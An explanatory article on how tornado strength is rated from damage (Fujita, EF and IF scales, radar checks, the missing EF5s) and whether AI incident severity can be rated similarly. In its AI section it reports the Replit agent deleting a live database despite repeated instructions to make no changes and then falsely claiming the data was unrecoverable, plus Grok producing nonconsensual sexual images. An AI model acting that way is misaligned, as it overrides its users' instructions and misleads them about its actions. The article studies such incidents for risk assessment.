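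Before attributing the rise to AI, investigators would need to merge reports of the same attack, then check a sample of attacks from before and during the surge for traces of AI. Suppose they found AI in 30% of September's attacks and 80% of October's. If each report were a separate attack, AI-assisted attacks would have risen from 3 a day to about 42, and others from 7 to about 10. Nearly all of the increase would then involve AI. Investigators would still need to find out whether the attackers could have managed as many break-ins with their older tools, because an attacker who switches to AI raises the AI-assisted count even without carrying out more attacks.

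## How is a tornado's strength rated when its wind was never measured?

Japan's breach reports show how many people each leak affected, but not how capable the attackers were. Tornado records have a similar gap, because surveyors usually infer a tornado's strength from its damage. To do this, they need a damaged object whose strength they know. Open country has few such objects, so surveyors rate many strong tornadoes as weak. Tornadoes that nobody saw are also underreported.

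### Fujita's scale and why engineers objected to it

In 1971 Ted Fujita, a meteorologist at the University of Chicago, published a scale that now runs from F0 for light damage to F5 for "incredible" damage. He chose the wind speeds by drawing a smooth curve from the top of the Beaufort scale, which sailors use, to the speed of sound. He divided the curve into 12 steps and used only the lower ones. The lowest wind speed in each category is

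v = 6.302 × (F + 2)^1.5 metres per second

For F5 this gives 6.302 × 7^1.5, or about 117 metres per second (261 mph). *Where Have the EF5s Gone?* (Lyza, Brooks and Krocak, 2025) reports that Fujita suspected damage from even stronger winds would look the same as F5 damage.

None of these speeds came from measurements near damaged buildings, and Fujita called them experimental. The National Weather Service adopted the scale anyway in the mid-1970s. It also had tornadoes back to 1950 rated, mostly by students using historical documents such as newspaper stories.

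Engineers soon doubted the higher speeds. Many American houses are built to withstand only about 100 mph, so an empty foundation is poor evidence that the wind reached 261 mph rather than 160. Damage also depends on how long the wind lasts. In Jarrell, Texas, in 1997, houses near the centre of an F5 tornado were exposed to its winds for about three minutes, and two engineers later suggested that F3 winds could have done the damage.

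Construction quality can change a rating even more. After a tornado in La Plata, Maryland, in 2002, surveyors rated several homes F5 because the tornado had swept them off their foundations. Marshall, Brown-Giammanco and colleagues, in *On the Current Revision of the Enhanced Fujita (EF) Scale*, report that a later inspection found no anchors holding these homes down, which lowered their rating to F1. The tornado's final overall rating was F4.

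The United States replaced the Fujita scale with the Enhanced Fujita (EF) scale in February 2007. The new scale kept the six categories but lowered the wind speeds at the top:

| Category | Fujita scale (mph) | Enhanced Fujita scale (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40–72 | 65–85 |
| 1 | 73–112 | 86–110 |
| 2 | 113–157 | 111–135 |
| 3 | 158–207 | 136–165 |
| 4 | 208–260 | 166–200 |
| 5 | 261–318 | over 200 |

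Fujita's speeds are averages over the time the wind takes to travel a quarter of a mile, while the EF speeds are three-second gusts at a height of 10 metres over open ground. The difference in averaging time matters little at the top of Fujita's scale, where a 261 mph wind covers a quarter of a mile in about 3.4 seconds.

### Rating a tornado step by step

Surveyors first choose a damage indicator, a type of object whose damage they can use to estimate wind speed. The EF scale has 28 indicators, including houses, schools, shopping malls, power poles and trees. Surveyors then match the damage to one of the degrees listed for that indicator. For each degree, the scale gives an expected wind speed for normal construction, a lower bound for weak construction and an upper bound for strong construction.

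*The Enhanced Fujita Scale (EF Scale)*, from the Storm Prediction Center, gives the example of a tornado that knocks down walls in a residential neighbourhood. The homes fall under damage indicator 2, one- and two-family residences, and the collapse of most bottom-floor walls is degree 8 out of 10. The expected wind speed for that degree is 152 mph, with a lower bound of 127 and an upper bound of 178. The damage is rated EF3 because 152 mph is within that category's range of 136 to 165 mph.

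The bounds leave surveyors a lot of discretion. If the walls were poorly attached, the surveyors could go down to 127 mph, which is EF2. If the builders had used steel clips to hold the roof against hurricanes, they could go up to 178 mph, which is EF4. Other degrees of damage to a house have similar ranges:

| Damage to the house | Lower bound (mph) | Expected (mph) | Upper bound (mph) | Expected rating | Possible ratings |
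|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken windows and glass doors | 79 | 96 | 114 | EF1 | EF0–EF2 |
| Large parts of the roof gone, most walls standing | 105 | 122 | 143 | EF2 | EF1–EF3 |
| Most walls collapsed, except around small interior rooms | 127 | 152 | 178 | EF3 | EF2–EF4 |
| All walls down | 142 | 170 | 198 | EF4 | EF3–EF4 |
| House destroyed, foundation swept clean | 165 | 200 | 220 | EF4 | EF3–EF5 |

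The tornado's rating is the highest that surveyors find credible anywhere along its path. Suppose a tornado breaks the windows of one house (96 mph), flattens most walls of a second (152 mph) and sweeps away a third. The expected wind speed for the third house's damage is 200 mph, but the surveyors find that the house had no anchor bolts and choose the lower bound of 165. The tornado is then an EF3 with estimated winds of 165 mph. If the surveyors had missed the lack of bolts, they would have rated it an EF4.

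Damage to an average house can never justify an EF5 rating, because even the house's complete removal has an expected wind speed of 200 mph, the top of EF4. According to Lyza and colleagues, only four of the 28 indicators have expected speeds in the EF5 range: large shopping malls, mid-rise buildings, high-rise buildings and institutional buildings. A tornado on the Great Plains is unlikely to hit any of them.

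The wind speeds are still partly guesswork. When the scale's designers began in 2001, no published study had measured the wind at a damaged building, and few had calculated the speed at which a real structure fails, so the designers asked a panel of experts to estimate a speed for each degree of damage. This was probably the best method available, but it means surveyors could agree perfectly and all be wrong about the wind speed.

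### Weak buildings and empty fields

The Enhanced Fujita (EF) scale groups buildings mainly by function, such as a house or a school, and assumes typical American construction, so Canada and Japan had to adapt it to their own buildings. The International Fujita (IF) scale, first published in complete form by the European Severe Storms Laboratory in 2023, groups buildings by sturdiness instead. Surveyors can then put a flimsy school and a flimsy shop in the same category, and compare damage across countries with different building styles.

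The IF scale also makes its uncertainty easier to see. *The International Fujita (IF) Scale for tornado and wind damage assessments* (Groenemeijer, Bock and colleagues) gives each category a central wind speed with an error of about 20% either way. IF3 is centred on 80 metres per second and covers roughly 64 to 96, while IF4 is centred on 105 and covers roughly 84 to 126, so a wind of 90 could belong to either. The scale adds half steps such as IF1.5 for weaker winds, which surveyors have more experience of judging.

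A scale based on damage cannot rate a tornado that had nothing to damage. For decades, Weather Service offices rated such tornadoes F0 or EF0 by default, so the record did not distinguish weak tornadoes from those of unknown strength. Since 2016, offices have been able to enter EFU, for "unknown", if a tornado did no damage or surveyors could not reach its path. Edwards, Brooks and Cohn (2021), in *Changes in Tornado Climatology Accompanying the Enhanced Fujita Scale*, found only 111 EFU entries from 2016 to 2018, about 3% of the tornadoes in those years.

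EFU handles only the easiest case, a tornado that damages nothing surveyors can rate. Suppose a tornado with 180 mph winds crosses 10 km of pasture, and its outer edge, with winds of 95 mph, breaks the windows of a single farmhouse. The farmhouse is a damage indicator, so surveyors will rate the tornado EF1, and the rating won't show that its strongest winds were EF4 but crossed only grass.

### Checking the ratings with radar

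To find out how large such errors are, researchers need wind measurements that don't depend on buildings. *Supercell tornadoes are much stronger and wider than damage-based ratings indicate* (Wurman, Kosiba and colleagues, 2021) uses measurements from truck-mounted radars driven close to tornadoes on the Plains between 1995 and 2006. All the tornadoes came from supercells, the large rotating thunderstorms that produce most deadly tornadoes. The team mapped the winds in 120 tornadoes and could match 82 with official ratings.

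A Doppler radar measures only how fast rain and debris move towards it or away from it. The team therefore had to add part of the tornado's own movement:

peak wind = measured speed, adjusted for resolution + forward speed × sin(θ)

Here θ (theta) is the angle between the radar beam and the tornado's direction of travel. If the tornado crosses the beam at a right angle at 10 metres per second, the formula adds the full 10. The formula assumes the tornado is roughly symmetrical, so that on one side its rotation and forward movement point the same way and their speeds add.

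On average, the official ratings of the 82 tornadoes were 1.5 categories too low, or about 20 metres per second (45 mph). Some of the EF0 ratings were defaults assigned without a survey, but the average difference was still 1.2 categories for the 45 tornadoes that the Weather Service had rated 1 or higher. In one extreme case, radar data indicated EF4 winds of 82 metres per second in a May 2004 tornado in rural Nebraska that was officially rated EF0.

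Between 20% and 25% of the tornadoes measured by radar had winds capable of EF4 or EF5 damage, depending on how close to the ground and how fine the radar measurements had to be. Of all the tornadoes the Weather Service recorded in the same four states in May and June of those years, only 1% were rated EF4 or EF5.

Most of that contrast may come from which storms the team chased. They went out on days when forecasters expected strong tornadoes and chose the most promising storms. Their sample was stronger than usual even by the official ratings, with 7% of the 82 matched tornadoes rated 4 or 5, compared with 1% of all tornadoes in the area. So the study does not show that a fifth of all American tornadoes could cause EF4 damage. The average error of 1.2 to 1.5 categories is more reliable, because it compares two estimates for the same tornado. Even this error is probably smaller in the Southeast,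 where there are more buildings for a tornado to hit.

The estimated amount of underrating also depends on which wind speeds are assigned to each rating. The tornadoes all occurred before 2007, so their official ratings were on the old Fujita scale. Wurman and colleagues converted these ratings to EF wind speeds, counting an F3 as 67 metres per second, whereas the middle of Fujita's original range was about 82. Groenemeijer and colleagues point out that the radar measurements, which reach 144 metres per second, fit Fujita's original speeds fairly well. Part of the underrating of strong tornadoes may therefore come from the EF scale's lower wind speeds rather than from a lack of buildings.

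Radar measurements are also difficult to compare with a three-second gust at 10 metres. The radar measured most of these winds more than 60 metres above the ground. Wurman and colleagues think the height difference matters little, or makes their estimates too low, because the few detailed measurements suggest tornado winds are about as strong near the ground, or slightly stronger.

The length of the gust is a bigger problem, since some of the radar measurements capture gusts shorter than a second, which are always at least as strong as the three-second average around them. One study implies that, outside tornadoes, a 0.1-second gust is about 17% stronger than a three-second one. In a rare tornado that passed over a wind gauge, the strongest 0.05 seconds were at least 60% stronger than the three-second gust. The median radar wind for the 82 tornadoes was 61 metres per second, and subtracting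 the average difference of 20 gives about 41 for the official estimate. Converting the radar median to a three-second gust gives 52 with the 17% figure, which would leave about half of the gap, and 38 with the 60% figure, which would eliminate it.

The larger correction is probably too strong, because it comes from a single tornado and a radar already averages over a volume of air. Even that correction would not justify the Nebraska rating, since 82 ÷ 1.6 is about 51 metres per second, which is still an EF2 wind. Nobody knows exactly how long a gust must last to break a house. Groenemeijer and colleagues chose the instantaneous wind for the IF scale because videos show tornadoes lifting cars within a fraction of a second.

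A later study avoided some of the sampling problems by using the Weather Service's fixed radars. According to the National Severe Storms Laboratory's *How fast are the fastest winds on Earth?*, it covered 105 tornadoes between 2011 and 2023, including some in the Southeast, with official ratings from EF0 to EF4. The radar estimates were often higher than the damage-based ones, and the difference grew with the tornado's strength. This makes it unlikely that the earlier result came only from chasing unusual storms on the Plains. The question of gusts remains open, because if short gusts are stronger by a fixed percentage, the difference in mph will also grow with wind speed.

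### How many strong tornadoes the record is missing

Potvin and colleagues estimated the effect of underrating on the long-term record by fitting their model of population density and reporting separately to tornadoes with different ratings. For the central United States from 1975 to 2018, they found:

| Rating | Recorded per year | Estimated per year | Share recorded with this rating |
|---|---|---|---|
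| F0 or EF0 | 349 | 691 | 53% |
| F1 or EF1 | 220 | 562 | 39% |
| F2 or EF2 and above | 111 | 329 | 34% |

The record undercounts F0 tornadoes by a factor of 1.9 and tornadoes capable of F2 damage or worse by a factor of 2.9 (credible interval 2.4 to 4.0). Although strong tornadoes are larger, last longer and are easier to notice, they are undercounted more because a tornado must hit something that shows its strength to be rated F2. In the emptiest areas, the model's lowest reporting rate is 36% for F0 tornadoes and 13% for F2 and above.

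Strong tornadoes that are rated as weak can hide how many weak ones were missed. Suppose 100 weak and 100 strong tornadoes strike a rural area. People report 50 of the weak ones and 90 of the strong ones, but surveyors find enough damage to rate only 30 as strong. The other 60 are rated as weak, so the record has 30 strong tornadoes and 50 + 60 = 110 weak ones. It undercounts strong tornadoes by a factor of more than three and slightly overcounts weak ones. Underrating likewise makes the factor of 1.9 for F0 tornadoes in the real data lower than it would otherwise be.

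The raw data support the model, because the average rating of reported tornadoes drops sharply as population density falls from about 10 people per square kilometre to 0.1. If surveyors rated every reported tornado correctly, the average should be higher in thinly populated areas, where weak tornadoes more often go unnoticed. Underrating must therefore lower the average there by more than missing weak tornadoes raises it.

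The factor of 2.9 is probably too low. The model estimates how many tornadoes would have been rated F2 or above if the whole region had been as densely populated as its towns, defined as areas with at least about 195 people per square kilometre. But even in a town, a tornado can miss the sturdiest buildings or destroy only houses that would have fallen in a weaker wind. Potvin and colleagues find that their corrected ratings are much closer to the official ones than to those from truck-mounted radars. The correction adjusts rural ratings to match those in towns, so it does not fix errors that affect both.

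A lack of buildings affects records of a tornado's path length less than it affects strength ratings. Potvin and colleagues estimate that the record contains 56% of tornadoes with damage paths longer than 5 miles, compared with 34% of those capable of F2 damage. A tornado with a long path is more likely to hit something it can damage. Stronger tornadoes also tend to travel farther, so path length may be a better guide than ratings to where strong tornadoes occur, though Potvin and colleagues see no clear way to test this.

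### When a new scale changes the trend

The designers of the EF scale wanted its categories to match the old ones, so that an F3 and an EF3 would mean the same damage and researchers could combine the records. Edwards and colleagues tested this by comparing the last 12 years of the old scale with the first 12 years of the new one. The two periods had almost the same number of tornadoes, 14,734 and 14,602, but the ratings had shifted upwards:

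| Rating | 1995–2006 (Fujita scale) | 2007–2018 (EF scale) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.5% | 54.9% |
| 1 | 25.9% | 32.8% |
| 2 | 7.7% | 9.1% |

Someone unaware of the new scale might conclude that tornadoes had become stronger. Adding the EFU category explains very little of the shift. From 2016 to 2018, EF0 tornadoes made up 51.4% of those with a numerical rating, and counting every EFU as an EF0 would raise this only to 52.9%.

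The average recorded width of a damage path jumped from 89 to 151 metres, with most of the increase coming right when the scale changed. Edwards and colleagues started their comparison in 1995 because the Weather Service switched that year from recording average widths to recording maximum ones, so that switch cannot explain the jump. They have no proof of what did, but it would be an extraordinary coincidence if real tornadoes had suddenly become 70% wider in the year the new scale was introduced.

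Such errors multiply when researchers combine several measures into one index of severity. The destruction potential index is

length × width × (rating + 1)

Between the two periods, its average roughly doubled even among tornadoes with the same rating. That increase came entirely from longer and wider recorded paths, which depend on how surveyors measure the damage.

Rating practice reduced the number of tornadoes rated at the top of the scale. Edwards and colleagues calculated what share of tornadoes rated at least 1, 2 or 3 were also rated at least one category higher. The average share was about a quarter from 1975 to 1995 but had fallen close to a tenth by 2018. A drop from a quarter to a tenth would cut the number rated 4 or 5 from about 16 to one in every 1,000 tornadoes rated at least 1. Individual years vary a lot, but Edwards and colleagues think rating practice strongly influenced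 a decline this large.

Correcting for population density does not remove these effects. In Potvin and colleagues' five-year estimates, tornadoes capable of F2 damage became significantly less common between 1975 and 2018. The model assumes that surveyors in populous areas apply the same rating standard throughout the period, so if they all become stricter, its estimates will show weaker tornadoes.

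### Twelve years without an EF5

After an EF5 tornado hit Moore, Oklahoma, in May 2013, the Weather Service did not rate another tornado EF5 for 12 years. Lyza and colleagues compared this gap with ratings going back to 1880. At least one F5 or EF5 occurred in 59 of the 134 years up to 2013, so 56% of years had none. If years are independent, the probability of ten years in a row without one is 0.56^10, or 0.3%.

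This figure exaggerates how unusual the gap is, because researchers noticed that the decade had no EF5s before they chose to study it. Under the same assumptions, the chance of at least one gap of ten years or more between 1880 and 2023 is about one in six. The stronger evidence comes from how surveyors rated houses.

On the Fujita scale, a well-built house swept off its foundation was F5 damage. On the EF scale, it is normally EF4, partly because of rounding. The designers originally calculated EF4 as 168 to 199 mph and EF5 as 200 to 234 mph. They then rounded the upper limits to multiples of five, which moved 200 mph, the wind speed expected to cause this damage, from EF5 to EF4.

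Surveyors did not apply this strictly at first. They rated a tornado in Hackleburg, Alabama, EF5 in 2011, although they noted anchors in only one of the dozens of homes it had swept away. They also considered how far it had thrown vehicles. In Joplin, Missouri, the same year, engineers concluded that weaker winds could have caused the damage to all 22 houses that surveyors had first rated EF5. Other researchers defended the EF5 rating because the tornado had moved heavy concrete parking stops.

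Lyza and colleagues then looked for EF4 tornadoes with estimated winds of 190 to 200 mph. If these counted as EF5s, 55.6% of years between 1880 and 2023 would have no top-rated tornado, almost the same as the 56.0% before the gap. (The article calls these figures the share of years with such a tornado, but its own counts show that they are the share without one.) The National Severe Storms Laboratory's *Where Have All the EF5 Tornadoes Gone?* describes the gap as "highly unlikely to be rooted in natural causes".

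Even with the lower threshold, the two eras differ in the share of tornadoes that receive the top rating. Under the Fujita scale from 1973 onwards, 0.16% of tornadoes rated F1 or higher were F5s. The official figure for the EF scale up to 2022 is 0.10%, but counting the additional tornadoes would raise it to 0.27%. Lyza and colleagues attribute this excess to the extraordinary outbreak of April 2011. The number of years with an EF5 is less sensitive to a single outbreak, because all the tornadoes it adds fall in the same year.

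The gap ended with a tornado near Enderlin, North Dakota, which killed three people on 20 June 2025. Surveyors first rated it a high-end EF3 because they lacked damage indicators that would justify a higher rating. The tornado had swept a farmstead's foundation clean, but poor anchoring limited the rating there. On 6 October, the National Weather Service's *Enderlin Tornado #1 Upgraded to EF-5* (2025) announced the upgrade to EF5, with winds of more than 210 mph.

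The new evidence came from a freight train. The tornado had tipped over fully loaded grain cars and thrown an empty tanker car about 145 metres. Trains are not among the scale's 28 indicators, so engineers calculated the wind needed to throw the tanker that far. According to Western University's *CSSL/NTP assists NWS with rating historic EF5 tornado in US* (2025), they relied on a 2024 study of how far tornadoes carry large, compact objects, in which more than 50 metres generally indicated EF5 winds.

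If the track had been empty that night, surveyors would probably have rated a tornado with the same winds EF3. The rating also depended on a method that did not exist when they assessed most earlier tornadoes. If surveyors now use it regularly, EF5 ratings may become more common without tornadoes getting stronger.

Engineers and meteorologists are working on a new standard that would add damage indicators and describe how to estimate winds from radar, fallen trees and engineering calculations. This should make individual ratings more accurate, but it could cause another break in the record. Researchers can adjust for such a break more easily if surveyors record the wind estimate and the reasons for it along with the category. For example, Lyza and colleagues were able to test a threshold of 190 mph because the EF records include a wind speed for each tornado, while the older records contain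 only a whole number from 0 to 5.

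## Can the severity of AI incidents be rated from the harm observed?

The harm observed in an AI incident shows how bad the outcome was but is a poor guide to how dangerous the AI's behaviour was. An agent that deletes a company's customer records can ruin the company if there is no backup, but causes only a nuisance if there is one. Severity scales for AI incidents rate these two cases differently, much as the tornado scale rates the same wind higher in a town than over pasture.

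### The scales in use

Several current scales build on work by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) defines AI harm as harm, or potential harm, that would not have arisen without the behaviour of an AI system. It separates tangible harm, such as a broken arm, from intangible harm, such as distress. It also separates events, in which harm definitely occurred, from issues, in which it could have occurred. A near miss is an issue in which harm was imminent. Hoffmann and Frase left the grading of severity for a later version of the framework.

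An earlier CSET classification graded severity from "negligible" to "critical", but each grade covered both harm that occurred and harm that nearly occurred. An incident was "severe" if a few people "were or were almost gravely injured or killed", so the grade alone does not show whether anyone was hurt. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page shows the results for about 100 incidents. CSET's annotators rated 46 of them negligible and six severe, and could not grade 16. In a separate field, they recorded 41 cases of harm and 15 near misses, and marked the other 44 as unclear.

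The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates incidents in 13 categories of harm, each with five levels. According to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, ten categories come from CSET's work. The tracker added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. MIT FutureTech, a research group, has published level definitions for the original ten categories, in a version it gave to experts for a survey. Two of the ten read:

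| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | None, or less than $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no loss of life | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 Substantial | Small-scale casualties (1–99) | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties to large-scale loss of life (up to 1 million) | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or an existential threat to humanity | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

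If a robotaxi breaks a pedestrian's leg, the physical harm is level 2. If the pedestrian dies, it is level 3, as it would be with 99 deaths. A scammer who uses a cloned voice to extort $13,000 from someone causes a level 2 financial loss, even if that was all the victim's savings. A loss of $50 billion fits no level, because it is too large for level 4 and too small for level 5.

The levels are ordinal, meaning that they rank harms but don't measure how far apart they are, so averages can mislead. Nine level 1 losses and one level 4 loss average 1.3, while ten level 2 losses average 2. But the first group totals at least $100 million and the second at most $10 million.

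Comparing levels between categories is even less reliable. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the scale to survey 272 experts. They warn that the same level may not mean the same amount of harm in every category. For example, they suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, a level 5 harm to democracy, might be closer to 100 million deaths than to the one million that mark level 5 for physical harm.

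Laws mostly use a single severity threshold instead of levels. Under the EU AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, object that developers have no measure of when harm to health becomes serious. California's SB 53 does use numbers, such as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage. These thresholds leave out a lot, including Gomez and colleagues' example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm.

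Both laws also usually require actual harm. In California, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, although a stolen model could be very dangerous before anyone uses it. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) goes further by separately defining serious hazards, where a hazard is an event that could lead to harm.

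### How well do raters agree?

A language model assigns the MIT tracker's ratings, because people could not read every report in time. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes an early version in which the model first summarised the reports on an incident and listed the harms. In a separate request, it then rated each harm from that list alone. Mylius kept the articles' commentary out of the second step because it had contributed to wrong ratings. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a rating one or two levels away from a human's. Disagreements were more common in categories with descriptive levels than in those with numerical ones.

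MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a more formal test. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents in the original ten categories, which gave 100 pairs of ratings. The team measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between the two ratings) ÷ (average squared difference expected by chance)

Squaring makes a two-level disagreement count four times as much as a one-level disagreement. The two reviewers scored 0.31, so their squared differences were only 31% smaller than they would be if their ratings were paired at random.

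The reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on a final rating for each harm. The team compared eight language models' ratings with these final ratings, and several models scored above 0.31 without any changes to their instructions. This doesn't quite show that the models are as good as a human reviewer, because the final ratings should contain fewer mistakes than either reviewer's own. A model only as accurate as one reviewer should therefore still score above 0.31 against them. The scores are also very uncertain because they are based on ten incidents.

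A model can also rate the same incident differently from one run to the next. When the team ran each model three times on the same incidents, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 69%, averaged over severity and four other classifications. Yet Haiku was among the best at matching the reviewers on severity. The tracker's operators plan to reclassify the whole database with an updated model. Rerating the old incidents along with the new ones should avoid the kind of break that the EF scale caused in the tornado record, but ratings that researchers downloaded before the change will no longer be comparable with those in the database.

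A larger problem than disagreement between raters is that even perfect raters would give level 1 to a dangerous failure that happened to do no harm. Such cases are hard to find in the tracker because its "negligible" level includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. Tornado records had the same problem before weather offices could enter a tornado's strength as unknown.

### A deleted database

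In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software executives called SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs code from plain-language instructions. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's live database, although Lemkin had repeatedly told it to make no changes. *Incident 1152* in the AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 18 July. By SaaStr's count, the database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

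The agent also falsely told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" but said that the company had backups and a "one-click restore", according to The Stack. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually.

Accounts of the Replit deletion's severity vary widely. The agent rated its own action 95 out of 100, according to Slashdot's *Replit Wiped Production Database, Faked Data to Cover Bugs, SaaStr Founder Says*. AIM's machine-written entry, OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), refers to "permanent data loss", and the AIID's entry to "significant data loss". The AIID's entry mentions that the agent's false claim delayed recovery, but AIM's doesn't mention recovery. heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports Lemkin's more modest view that the app was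 only a demo, though he lost around 100 hours of work. That figure may be too high, since SaaStr gives a similar one for the time spent on the app before the deletion.

The following estimates use the financial scale above and assume that an hour of work costs $50 and that rebuilding a record takes half an hour. Without a backup, someone would have had to rebuild about 2,400 records. The payment company and its loss are invented.

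| Situation | Estimated loss | Level |
|---|---|---|
| What happened: data restored, 100 hours lost | $5,000 | 1 |
| The same database without a backup | $60,000 for the records, plus the $5,000 | 2 |
| A payment company's main database without a backup | $20 million | 3 |

The agent does the same thing in all three rows. The first two differ in severity because of the backup, and the second and third because of the value of the data. Lemkin's database was too small for its loss to exceed level 2, so even someone who rated the incident as if there were no backup would learn little about how much harm the agent could do elsewhere.

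The agent's false statement about recovery makes the case worse than it appears in the first row. A user who believed it might have given up on the data, or started rebuilding the database by hand and made recovery harder. Lemkin later told Fortune that the right response would have been to challenge the agent's claim.

In another case rated by Gomez and colleagues, security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords for software. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual severity at 2 to 3 and the potential severity, if attackers had exploited the flaw, at 4 to 5. A scale based only on observed harm would give the lower rating, which depended on who found the database first.

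### What an EF-style rating would need

The EF scale estimates wind speed from damage by accounting for how strong the damaged object was. A comparable scale for AI would estimate how much harm the same behaviour would do under standard conditions. No such scale appears to exist, so the one sketched here is only an illustration, with invented levels.

It would start with a list of standard targets that AI can harm, equivalent to the EF scale's houses and trees. They might include live databases, bank accounts, road users and people who ask a chatbot for advice. Each target would have its own degrees of harm, with an expected rating and bounds. For a live business database, the entries could be:

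| What the agent did | Lower bound | Expected | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed a few records against instructions | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Deleted or corrupted part of the database | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Deleted the whole database | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Acted where it could reach no valuable data | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The numbers are levels of financial loss from the MIT scale. Each is an estimate of what the same behaviour would cost a standard victim, which here is a large company with ordinary access controls and no usable backup.

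The rating should take into account any safeguards that stood between the agent and the data, such as a rule that a person must approve every deletion. If the agent got past a strong safeguard, it could probably do the same elsewhere, so the rating should move towards the upper bound. If there was no such safeguard, the rating should move towards the lower bound, just as surveyors rate a tornado lower when a flattened house had no anchor bolts. Backups should not affect the rating, because they reduce the harm after the agent has acted and so aren't evidence of how dangerous the agent was.

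The Replit agent deleted the whole database, which gives an expected rating of 3. According to heise, Replit used the same database for testing and for the live app at the time, so no technical barrier kept the agent away from live data. Access controls at the standard company might well have blocked the command, which supports the lower bound of 2. However, the agent ignored repeated instructions, which is some evidence that it would also do so elsewhere. A reasonable rating on this scale is therefore 2, with a range of 2 to 3, compared with a realised harm of 1.

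An assessor rating the hazard would also need to adjust for the victim's vulnerability, but in the opposite direction from the one Gomez and colleagues propose. They want severity scales to give higher ratings when the victims are children or people with mental illness, since the same content can do them more harm. This makes sense for rating harm, but to rate the hazard, an assessor has to ask how the same chatbot reply would affect a standard user. If a mildly misleading reply puts someone with psychosis in hospital, the harm is severe, but the same reply might have done most people no harm.

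However, rating severity for a standard user could hide dangers to vulnerable users. Chatbots have so many users that some will certainly have psychosis, so a company cannot dismiss harm to them as bad luck. A better scale might give two ratings, one for a standard user and one for a vulnerable user.

The unknown category would separate untested failures from harmless ones. If an agent wipes an empty test database, nobody can tell from the damage whether it would have stopped at real data, so the case should not count as level 1. Analysts should also report how many incidents are rated unknown, because a scale that rated only well-documented cases would have its own reporting bias.

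### Where the analogy fails

AI failures have no agreed common quantity like wind speed, which is physical and which radar can check. The sketch rates an imagined harm to an imagined company, which no instrument can measure. If one assessor pictures a bank and another a chain of hairdressers, they may rate the same deletion differently without either being wrong.

Some kinds of failure involve a measurable quantity, such as how fast a robotaxi was travelling when it hit someone or how much money an agent could move without approval. But these quantities have no common unit, so AI incidents might need several separate severity scales. A level 3 data deletion would then not be comparable with a level 3 deepfake.

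Psychological harm is harder to rate because it often leaves nothing for an assessor to examine. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a child who sees a violent video. Someone in the room might see the child cry, but the harm could occur without tears or a witness. Hospital admissions and deaths would be the obvious indicators for a psychological scale because they leave records, but they would capture only the worst outcomes and miss people who suffered for months without seeking help.

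Harm that is small for each person but affects many people also gets low ratings. Early in 2026, thousands of users had xAI's chatbot Grok make sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. Gomez and colleagues judge that a single image might rate 2 or 3, while millions together would reach 4 or 5. But when they applied the written definitions to the whole incident, it reached level 3 in several categories and level 4 in none. The scale has no way to combine ratings across categories.

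The tornado methods don't work for continuing harms. A tornado has a beginning and an end, and its rating describes its strongest moment. For continuing harms, Gomez and colleagues propose adapting the way banks handle fraud. Banks expect some fraud and act when losses exceed a set limit. A chatbot company could similarly track the share of users who show signs of a mental health crisis and report an unusual rise. This measures a change in harm, which may be more useful than giving years of conversations a single severity level.

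Press coverage can also distort ratings. If raters treat unreported harm as negligible, an incident with more articles can look more serious, because each article may mention a harm that the others left out. Suppose two incidents cause harm in the same three categories, and each article has a 50% chance of mentioning each category. On average, a rater will find 1.5 of the categories for an incident with one article and 2.9 for an incident with five. The AIID has five reports on the Replit deletion but only one on a similar case that month, in which Google's Gemini coding tool reportedly deleted a user's files.

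More coverage can also lower a rating. The first stories about Replit emphasised the destroyed data, and later ones explained that it was recoverable. Researchers could test whether more coverage usually raises or lowers ratings by rating each incident twice, once from its first report and once from all its reports. If ratings usually rise with the number of reports, part of any increase in rated severity could come from journalists writing more about each case. Removing commentary, as Mylius does, should reduce the effect of dramatic language, but it cannot supply facts that no article mentioned.

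### Ratings that are good enough to use

These objections rule out a single precise scale, but rough ratings can still help people make decisions. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that where there is little historical data, assessors should use broad bands, such as factors of ten, and state their assumptions. A regulator could decide to investigate every incident whose potential severity might reach level 4. It would then investigate the Moltbook case, without needing to know whether its potential severity was 4 or 5, and leave the Replit case to the company.

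The rule would fail if assessors gave nearly everything an upper bound of 4 to be safe, since the regulator could not investigate every case. Writing down the degrees of harm for each target would limit this, and assessors could test them on a shared set of incidents before using them. Gomez and colleagues show that assessors can consider potential harm without flagging everything. When they applied their own criteria to ten cases, five called for escalation, two for a lower-level alert and three for no international response.

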